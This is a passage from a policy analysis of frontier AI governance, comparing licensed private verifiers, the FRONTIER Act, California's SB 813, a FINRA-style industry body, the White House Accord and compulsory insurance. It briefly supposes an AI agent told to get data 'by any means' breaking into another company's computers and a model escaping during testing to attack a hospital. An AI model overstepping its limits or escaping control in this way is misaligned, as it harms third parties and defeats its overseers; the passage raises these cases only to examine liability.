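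Foreign developers are harder to control. Suppose a foreign developer could earn $7 billion by releasing early while its rival waits, or $4 billion if it also waits. Barring the developer from a market would make waiting more profitable only if that market provides more than about 43% of its sales. No ban would stop a developer that gives its weights away.

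## Licensed private verifiers with legal protection as the reward

A government that lacks the staff to examine frontier models itself could decide what outcomes it wants and license several private organisations to verify them. Each developer would choose one of these verifiers and pay it to inspect the company and certify that it meets the required standard. The government would monitor the verifiers and revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

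Some versions of this design are compulsory. Others reward developers that volunteer with a safe harbour from some lawsuits.

### From regulatory markets to private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", partly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, but they can choose which one and switch. Because the regulators compete for customers, they have a reason to invent cheaper and better methods of inspection, including methods that use AI.

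The case for private regulators rests on how little governments know about the most advanced AI models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that a researcher can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, while these models stay inside companies that keep their methods secret. The paper also proposes a national register, in which developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Businesses could buy only registered models, so the government could quickly halt sales by suspending a registration, which private regulators have no power of their own to do.

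Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the argument for regulating companies rather than models, turned regulatory markets into a voluntary scheme. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out seven provisions:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private verifiers that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
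2. Developers can opt in. Each verifier publishes standards for safety and security, and audits its developers once a year.
3. Nobody can sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission periodically audits and relicenses the verifiers.
5. A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
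6. A verifier can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent verifier, such as one that ignores a developer's breaches.

The seventh provision is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. But if one verifier certified most developers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it.

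### What the safe harbour covers

If the developer in the earlier hospital example had been certified, the patient's family could not have sued it, because a criminal had misused the model. They could have sued only the criminal, who had no money.

The family could still sue if the model had escaped from the developer during testing and attacked the hospital on its own. Ball's proposal keeps developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, so the safe harbour would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Developers would also remain subject to ordinary corporate liability, such as for workplace accidents, and to claims under consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes.

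The boundary between customer misuse and model failure may be hard to draw for AI agents. Suppose a customer carelessly tells an agent to get some data by any means, and the agent breaks into another company's computers. The developer would call this misuse, and the victim would call it a model failure.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He thinks AI will have so many uses that a developer could foresee almost any harm. He also expects plaintiffs to pursue the company with the most money, regardless of who was most at fault. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest of the three companies to sue.

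These are good reasons to worry about unlimited liability, but the telephone comparison is flawed because a phone company can do little about fraud without listening to calls, whereas developers can make misuse much harder, as Astra's improved refusal rate shows. Ball also notes that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. However, that programme pays victims instead of having them sue, and a safe harbour alone pays them nothing.

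Ball would accept weaker protection. The safe harbour could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. For larger ones, courts could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could have no protection. Removing protection for larger incidents suits the release case best, since it would leave the developer fully liable for a $1 trillion disaster.

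### When a developer would opt in

Opting in makes financial sense if certification costs less than the liability it removes. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the assets that courts can reach, as before. Let *s* be the share of the risk that comes from misuse and *q* the chance that victims would win. Then:

expected liability avoided = *q* × *s* × *p* × min(*H*, *A*)

Suppose a developer has $200 billion in reachable assets and has waited six months, so that *p* is 0.1%. If 60% of the risk comes from misuse and victims would win half the time, certification saves the developer $60 million. It should opt in if the audits and any extra safeguards cost less than that.

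If the same developer were certified without waiting, *p* would be 1% and the saving would be $600 million. Certification is worth ten times as much to a developer whose model is ten times as dangerous, so the developers that least deserve certification gain the most from it.

Strict verifiers would prevent this, but the reward is too small to make developers wait. Suppose every verifier insists on the six-month wait, and certification is free and removes all liability. If its rival waits, a developer gets $4 billion by waiting with a certificate and $5 billion by releasing now without one. If its rival releases, it gets $2 billion by waiting and $3 billion by releasing. The safe harbour reduces the gain from releasing early from $1.2 billion to $1 billion, so both developers still release. A developer would need more than $300 billion in reachable assets for waiting to be the better choice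 whatever its rival does, compared with $333 billion without the safe harbour.

Lenient verifiers would make matters worse. If they certified both developers without requiring them to wait, the developers would face no liability and would no longer want an agreement to wait, even a binding one.

A certificate could also attract customers. Ball thinks a good reputation may matter more to developers than an ordinary fine, especially when they sell to companies in regulated industries. In the release case, certification would have to add more than $1 billion in earnings to make a developer wait.

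### American laws and bills

Recent laws and bills usually call the verifier an independent verification organisation (IVO), and they have moved away from Ball's safe harbour. California's SB 813 once included a safe harbour for developers that met the standards of a state-accredited private organisation. The governor signed a version without it on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the bill as having failed.

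The signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires nothing of developers. By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from the company it audits, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. If someone sues a developer for harm, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a good audit may help the developer persuade a jury but does not guarantee that it will win.

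The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they could favour standards that suit their employers, as the steel-conduit makers did with the electrical code. The 2025 text of a related California measure, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and would have let people report misconduct.

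Connecticut has gone further towards legal protection. AI Frontiers reports that a law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs for a multi-year pilot. Their certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has ordered a study of the model.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It has three tiers:

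- All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents.
- A developer that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework. Each year it must hire an auditor to check that it follows the framework.
- A developer that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period must also hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

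A company can pass a compliance audit by following a weak policy, but an IVO can find the policy itself inadequate.

The IVO can see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and its work covers models the developer uses only internally. It must report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. If the IVO later learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

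The bill does not expressly require the developer to follow the recommendations, although regulations could, and a developer can release a model without waiting for the IVO's verdict. The IVO's strongest power is to alert the Secretary of Commerce, whom it must inform within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, internal use or deployment for 45 days, and after that for renewable periods of 90 days. In this bill, "imminent" describes a risk that already exists, even if the disaster might be far off. A 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster could therefore qualify, though a developer would probably dispute it.

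The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from liability but gives developers no safe harbour. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from the IVO's wilful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack caused by such a model could not sue the IVO, even for wilful misconduct.

| Question | Ball's proposal | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
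|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | A state or national legislature | California's legislature | Congress, if it passes the bill |
| Who picks the verifier? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What can it see? | Whatever its own standards require | Whatever its client agrees to show it | Unredacted records, staff and systems |
| What can it stop? | Nothing, but it can withdraw legal protection | Nothing | Nothing directly, but the Secretary can act on its warning |
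| Whom does it bind? | Developers that opt in | Nobody | The largest developers |
| What happens to liability after approval? | Claims over misuse by others end | The audit counts as evidence | The developer stays liable, but the IVO is mostly immune |
| Who can overrule it? | The licensing commission | The state agency, by ending its designation | The Commerce Department, with court review of suspensions |
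| What happens to state law? | It depends on which legislature acts | It adds to state law | States lose power over frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the state laws targeted by the proposal in the last row: California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 813 might survive because it places no obligations on developers. General laws such as negligence would also survive, so victims could still sue.

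In November, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues relay that the new version would override only less strict state laws, so any stricter parts of the Illinois law would survive. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, a danger that can grow inside a company long before it releases anything.

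### What an audit can establish

How informative a certificate is depends on the inspection behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. This is the best that current practice achieves, and the researchers recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The researchers want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At levels 3 and 4, auditors would take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level.

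Verifiers working today therefore cannot rule out that a developer has misled them. A level 2 audit could probably confirm that a developer in the release case had spent six months on safeguards, that the safeguards were running, and that managers had not overruled the safety staff. It could not show that the remaining risk was 0.1%, because auditors, like everyone else, have too little evidence about rare disasters.

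An audit can also become outdated within days, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals. They would review new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for faster changes. Ball's annual audit would be too infrequent by this standard unless the verifier added its own checks.

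The paper's contributors include Ball, who wants to limit developers' liability, and Weil, who wants to expand it. They may not have endorsed every recommendation, but people on both sides of the liability dispute evidently see a use for audits. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes frontier auditing, so it has an interest in the idea's success.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

The main objection to these schemes is that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, so a verifier that set high standards could lose customers. AI Frontiers published this objection in an essay that also appears on the website of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

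The temptation could be strong in the release case. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer that has not waited saves $600 million if a verifier certifies it, so it could pay the verifier a generous fee and still save far more than it paid.

Lenient verifiers also make certificates less informative. Suppose half the models submitted for certification carry a 0.1% risk and half carry a 1% risk, for an average of 0.55%. If a strict verifier passes all the safer models and 20% of the dangerous ones, the models it certifies carry an average risk of 0.25%. If a lenient verifier passes all the safer models and 80% of the dangerous ones, the average is 0.5%, so a customer learns almost nothing from its certificate.

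Developers can exploit even honest verifiers by applying to several. If three verifiers each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, a developer that can try all three has a 49% chance of getting the model certified. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with verifiers in place of developers. Requiring developers to disclose every earlier refusal would help.

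Other industries have had this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The commission that investigated the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Medical devices are a closer comparison, because European governments authorise private bodies to certify them and manufacturers choose among those bodies. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality controls. The certifier announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence.

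The best evidence that it matters how auditors are paid comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had long hired their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements, and later paid bonuses for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

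The experiment does not show which of these changes mattered most. Inspectors can measure smoke from a chimney much more easily than the chance of an AI disaster, so repeating an AI audit might be a less conclusive check on the first result. But that uncertainty also makes it easier for a lenient AI verifier to defend a favourable verdict, so who pays the verifier may matter even more.

### Assigning, suing and inspecting the verifiers

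The Gujarat result suggests that governments should assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a levy on the industry. Developers then couldn't reward verifiers for being lenient or punish them for being strict. But verifiers would no longer compete for customers, and Hadfield and Ball expect that competition to produce better methods. Officials could preserve some competition by giving more work to the verifiers whose findings proved most accurate. Random assignment would be safer than letting officials choose which verifier each company gets, because they might send the harshest one to a company they disliked.

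The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their independent verification organisation (IVO) but partly compensates for this with government oversight. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as inspectors in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. It must also revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This exception gives IVOs a reason to document the problems they find.

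Another remedy is to let victims sue a negligent verifier. French appeals courts held TÜV Rheinland liable to women with PIP implants in 2021, after years of conflicting rulings. The threat of a lawsuit should make verifiers more careful about ordinary harms, but they would be even less able than developers to pay for a catastrophe. A verifier with $100 million in assets that certified a model with a 1% chance of disaster would face an expected liability of $1 million, which its fee could easily exceed. Full liability might also drive good verifiers out of the business, which is a reason to limit what they owe. The FRONTIER Act goes further and frees them from paying even when they were plainly careless.

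A third approach is to oversee the verifiers. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for auditors of listed companies, inspect their work and discipline them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, appoints the board's members and approves its rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit body for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They would also restrict staff moves between auditors and developers, and standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for favourable terms.

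An oversight board makes bad audits easier to find but does not eliminate them. In 2023 the accounting board's inspectors concluded that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions. The board tends to select riskier audits, so the overall rate was probably lower. But these inspections took place two decades after Enron, in a profession with settled rules and far more experience than AI auditors have.

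All three remedies need enough qualified people, and many of those who qualify work for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making verifiers' staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. The caps would make verifiers more independent but could leave them with less expertise, at least until universities and public institutes trained more people.

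### Who decides what is safe enough

Private verifiers could ease the coordination problem by passing safety information between developers, which Ball expects to carry less antitrust risk than sharing it directly. But competing verifiers can set different requirements, so even a compulsory scheme might make one developer in the release case wait and let the other release. To prevent this, the government would have to set a common minimum. If the developers privately asked their verifiers to impose the same wait, a court could still treat that as an agreement between rivals.

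Ball's proposal does little for legitimacy. Each verifier writes its own standards, and the commission mainly checks whether the verifier is competent. A developer would then choose which of several private organisations decides how much risk the public must bear.

The FRONTIER Act has a better claim to legitimacy, because Congress would set the test and a public official would approve each IVO's methods. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. In the release case, a model passes easily if both developers wait. When both release now, a model could still pass if its customers gained more than $5 billion on top of the developer's earnings.

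The bill does not specify which benefits count or by how much they must exceed the risk. An IVO could approve a model with a much smaller margin of benefit over risk than Saunders would accept, and it would not have to give large disasters as much extra weight as the Dutch nuclear rule requires. The public could comment on the regulations for IVOs and later read a redacted version of each assessment. But the bill has no procedure for someone at risk to challenge an IVO's judgment that a developer's safeguards are good enough.

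## An industry body under public supervision

Competing verifiers might each hold developers to a different standard. A single organisation funded by the industry could instead write and enforce one set of rules for every developer, with a public agency approving the rules. Lawyers call this a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers have worked under one since the 1930s, and in 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for something similar.

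### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists FINRA's main jobs as writing and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation, licensing individual brokers and resolving disputes. Members' fees fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

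Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, so an expelled firm has to leave the business. FINRA's board, on which outsiders outnumber people from the industry, proposes the rules. The SEC publishes most proposals for comment before approving or rejecting them, and it can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms and can demand documents and testimony. A disciplinary panel can fine or expel a firm, which can then appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

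The public stages of that appeal matter legally. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot have that much unreviewed power. An AI body that blocked a release would probably need an equally quick review by a public official.

Supervision also changes what rivals may do together. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their private telephone wires to two Texas dealers without explanation. No agency had the power to review that order, so antitrust law applied. In 1975 the court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC power over them and the SEC had used it. The drawback of this protection was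 that the SEC had let brokers fix their commissions for about 40 years before ending the practice in May 1975.

### The same design for frontier developers

For AI, Congress would require every developer that sells frontier models in the United States to join the industry body. Members would give their test results to its staff, accept common conditions for release and open their companies to inspection. FINRA's practice of employing its own examiners suits AI better than the nuclear operators' practice of inspecting one another, because a rival's engineer would learn too many secrets. Engineers from competing companies could still help write the tests.

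In the release case, developers with $200 billion each in reachable assets would vote for a rule requiring both to wait six months, since each prefers waiting together to releasing together. The agency's approval would resolve the antitrust problem, provided the statute clearly gave it authority over such rules. The penalty for breaking the rule would have to exceed the $1.2 billion a developer would gain by releasing early. FINRA's 2021 penalty against the trading app Robinhood, its largest at the time, was about $70 million, so an AI body would have to rely on suspending developers from the market.

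A developer could also break the rule by passing off unfinished safeguards as complete. Detecting this takes an inspection, whereas a model's release is public. If the developer could gain the same $1.2 billion this way, and inspectors caught it half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $2.4 billion to deter it.

The members would not vote for the second six months of work, which costs them more than it saves them. If an agency could only approve or reject their six-month rule, rejecting it as too lenient would leave no rule. Both developers would then release now, and the expected harm would be $20 billion instead of $2 billion. An agency that could amend the rule, as the SEC can, could require the full year and reduce the expected harm to $0.2 billion.

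This power to amend is also the main source of the body's legitimacy. Agreeing among themselves does not give developers the right to accept risk on the public's behalf. When a supervisor can rewrite their rules, those rules are only proposals to officials who answer to an elected government.

Supervision can be slow. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed rule, about as long as the steps in ordinary rulemaking take. But some minor FINRA rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body could use this faster route for its technical tests.

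### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known plan of this kind is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. It proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Models that scored above certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as frontier-class, regardless of their country of origin or whether their weights were public. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

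At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

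The plan attracted unusual support from rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

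The difference matters most during the voluntary phase. A developer in the release case could submit its model, learn that it carried a 1% risk, and still get $1.2 billion more by releasing than by waiting. Only the compulsory phase would change its decision. Hassabis writes that this phase "could quickly follow", but he gives no date and does not say who would decide that the tests were ready.

A thirty-day review would be a great improvement on the three days that Apollo Research had with Astra. But like any check limited to releases, it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Hassabis would only encourage developers to follow good internal security practices. He also does not address competition law, although a coordinated slowdown is the kind of agreement that most needs legal protection.

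### A standards body without a supervisor

Within three days of Hassabis's essay, the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that by the end of that month the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight.

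*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the three companies' plan for an industry body, whose name is provisional. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were undecided. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but there was no public sign of a launch by early December.

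Rival firms can adopt binding rules together through FINRA because it has a public supervisor, and this body would lack that basis for cooperation without one. Developers already seem cautious about cooperating. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they tested only public models, although a safety body most needs to see unreleased ones. Lawfare suggests that they may have feared regulators' scrutiny if they shared unreleased models.

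An industry body may still get a public supervisor. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows FINRA well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter in mid-October, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told developers to report incidents. But a task force's permission would not give developers the antitrust protection that Congress gave brokers.

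### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
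2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An external auditor or evaluator tests the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and is responsible for getting problems fixed.

The first layer covers training, the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened. But the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Each company finds its own auditor, and there is no common testing method. The accord also does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop, so both developers in the release case could comply with all four layers and release now.

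Much of this had still not been done in December. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

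The accord could affect lawsuits even though it is not law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, including for companies that never signed. A victim might argue that a developer without an external auditor fell below the industry's own standard. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The president's support would not protect those meetings from antitrust law if the signatories discussed release dates.

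### Sharing warnings and admitting evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is useful, but the forum cannot make any developer wait. In July 2026, TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the forum, so its warnings did not reach every major developer.

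Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to have embedded evaluators. FINRA's examiners visit firms, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could watch a decision develop and notice if managers overruled the safety staff. But a company that invites evaluators can also ask them to leave. Under a supervised body, they could work for the body, report to the agency and stay even if the company disliked their findings. The milestones reported on 3 December cover external auditors but not this deeper access.

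Evaluators may also face legal trouble. In September Reuters reported that the FTC was expected to examine METR as part of its investigation of AI developers. The report, as relayed by NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, linked the demands for testimony to executives at the developers, not to METR. About two weeks later the FTC confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* said that outside organisations would receive subpoenas later, but did not name them. A subpoena to METR is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

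The FTC can question witnesses as well as suspects, so such a demand would not mean that METR had done anything wrong. But METR is a small non-profit, and it would have to spend time and pay legal fees to answer. A developer that expects its evaluators to become witnesses also has a reason to show them less, especially if they might see a written estimate of a catastrophic risk. An evaluator who reports a danger without permission could also be sued for breach of confidentiality.

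The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits, but not unlicensed evaluators. A narrower law could protect anyone who honestly reports a serious danger to the supervising agency. It should not excuse evaluators from answering the government's questions, since the agency needs their evidence to supervise the industry. Courts already give FINRA immunity from private lawsuits over its regulatory work, while the SEC can inspect FINRA's records.

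### Six questions for the industry's bodies

| Question | A supervised body on FINRA's model | The developers' planned authority | The White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Congress | Three developers | The signatories and the president |
| What can it see? | Members' models, records and staff | Undecided | Whatever each company shows its auditor |
| What can it stop? | Releases, and internal use if the statute says so | Undecided | Nothing |
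| Whom does it bind? | Every frontier developer that sells in the country | Developers that join | Six companies, by promise only |
| What happens to liability after approval? | No change unless the statute says otherwise | No change | No change, though the promises may become evidence |
| Who can overrule it? | The agency, then the courts | No outside body so far | Nobody outside each company |

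Liability would work much as it does for brokers, whose customers can still bring claims, usually in arbitration, against a firm that followed FINRA's rules. In an AI case, compliance with the body's rules would count in a developer's favour, and a disciplinary finding that it had released a model too early would help people harmed by the model make their case.

National supervision also leaves foreigners without a say. In 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and independent evaluators that would assess large-scale risks and coordinate the response to dangerous results. They thought existing evaluators were too alike, divided the work badly and had the wrong incentives. A consortium could spread expertise, but it would need governments to enforce its findings.

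The closest recent step is the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Six governments also signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

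### Large members, weak discipline and open models

An industry body can fail to police its large members when they have too much influence over it, as happened at FINRA's predecessor. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the body had failed to police these dealers, who had great influence within it. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims, and outsiders gained a majority on the body's board.

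Christie and Schultz could discover the pattern because share prices were public. Outsiders could not do the same with confidential safety tests, so the supervising agency would need the full results, and the public would need at least a summary.

Discipline could be even harder in AI. FINRA has thousands of members, so expelling one barely affects its income, but an AI body with six members paying equal fees would lose a sixth of its income. Congress could require suspended members to keep paying, but the body would still depend on its largest members for expertise and perhaps for computing power.

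Developers of open models have a different complaint. The three companies planning the Standards Authority sell their most capable models without publishing the weights, and might write tests around safeguards that only they can use, such as monitoring customers' conversations. An open model could then fail even if it were no more dangerous than a closed one. Hassabis's open-source board members would help prevent this. But some open models should fail a fair test more often than closed ones, because their developers cannot repair or withdraw them after release, so the 30 days beforehand would be the last chance to catch a fault.

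TechCentral says the clearest gap in Hassabis's plan is that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek submit their models. Barring these developers from the US market would work no better for this body than for a licensing agency.

The argument for accepting these weaknesses is that an industry-funded body could pay engineers more than a government agency can, buy the computing power that large tests require, and change a test within weeks. These advantages help with measuring the risk but not with deciding how much of it is acceptable. The supervising agency therefore needs enough staff of its own to question the estimate made by the body's experts and enough independence to set a stricter limit than they propose.

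## Compulsory insurance and shared liability among developers

If an agency, a private verifier or an industry body wrongly clears a dangerous model, it may lose its reputation or its licence, but it does not usually pay for the damage. The LawAI essay in AI Frontiers favours compulsory liability insurance because an insurer does pay for the damage it covers. A related proposal would make developers pay for one another's disasters, giving each a financial interest in how careful its rivals are.

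### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can charge a careless company more, require particular safeguards before it offers cover, inspect the company, and reject a claim if the company broke the terms of its policy. It can also refuse to insure the company, and where the law requires insurance, this has the same effect as refusing a licence.

But insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if companies had too little reason to take care beforehand and the insurer is well placed to correct this. He thinks frontier developers clearly meet the first condition, because they are racing for customers and their founders are overconfident. The second depends on several things, including whether the insurer is a mutual, which is owned by its customers.

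| What helps an insurer reduce harm | Why | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | Inspecting one large company is cheaper than inspecting thousands of small ones | Yes |
| Large policies for rare disasters | The insurer cannot afford to wait for claims and learn from them | Not without a legal requirement |
| Clear and strict liability | Preventing harm becomes a better investment than fighting claims | Unsettled in the United States |
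| A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual | It knows the industry, and its owners benefit from fewer accidents | None for catastrophes |
| Little competition between insurers | Competitors cannot copy an insurer's safety research and undercut its prices | No established market |

The liability rule matters because an insurer can reduce its payouts either by preventing harm or by winning lawsuits. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked companies, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The companies then learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

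Courts judge negligence largely by industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can also save money by keeping that practice from improving. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which better industry standards do not increase what the insurer owes.

### Evidence from other industries

In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Other things also changed in those two decades, so the whole decline cannot be attributed to insurers. A study of American drivers better isolates the effect of insurers on safety. Drivers who let an insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once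 monitored.

Studies of pollution support Trout's view that insurance works best for large, rare accidents. Insurance seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes seems to have increased small, frequent pollution.

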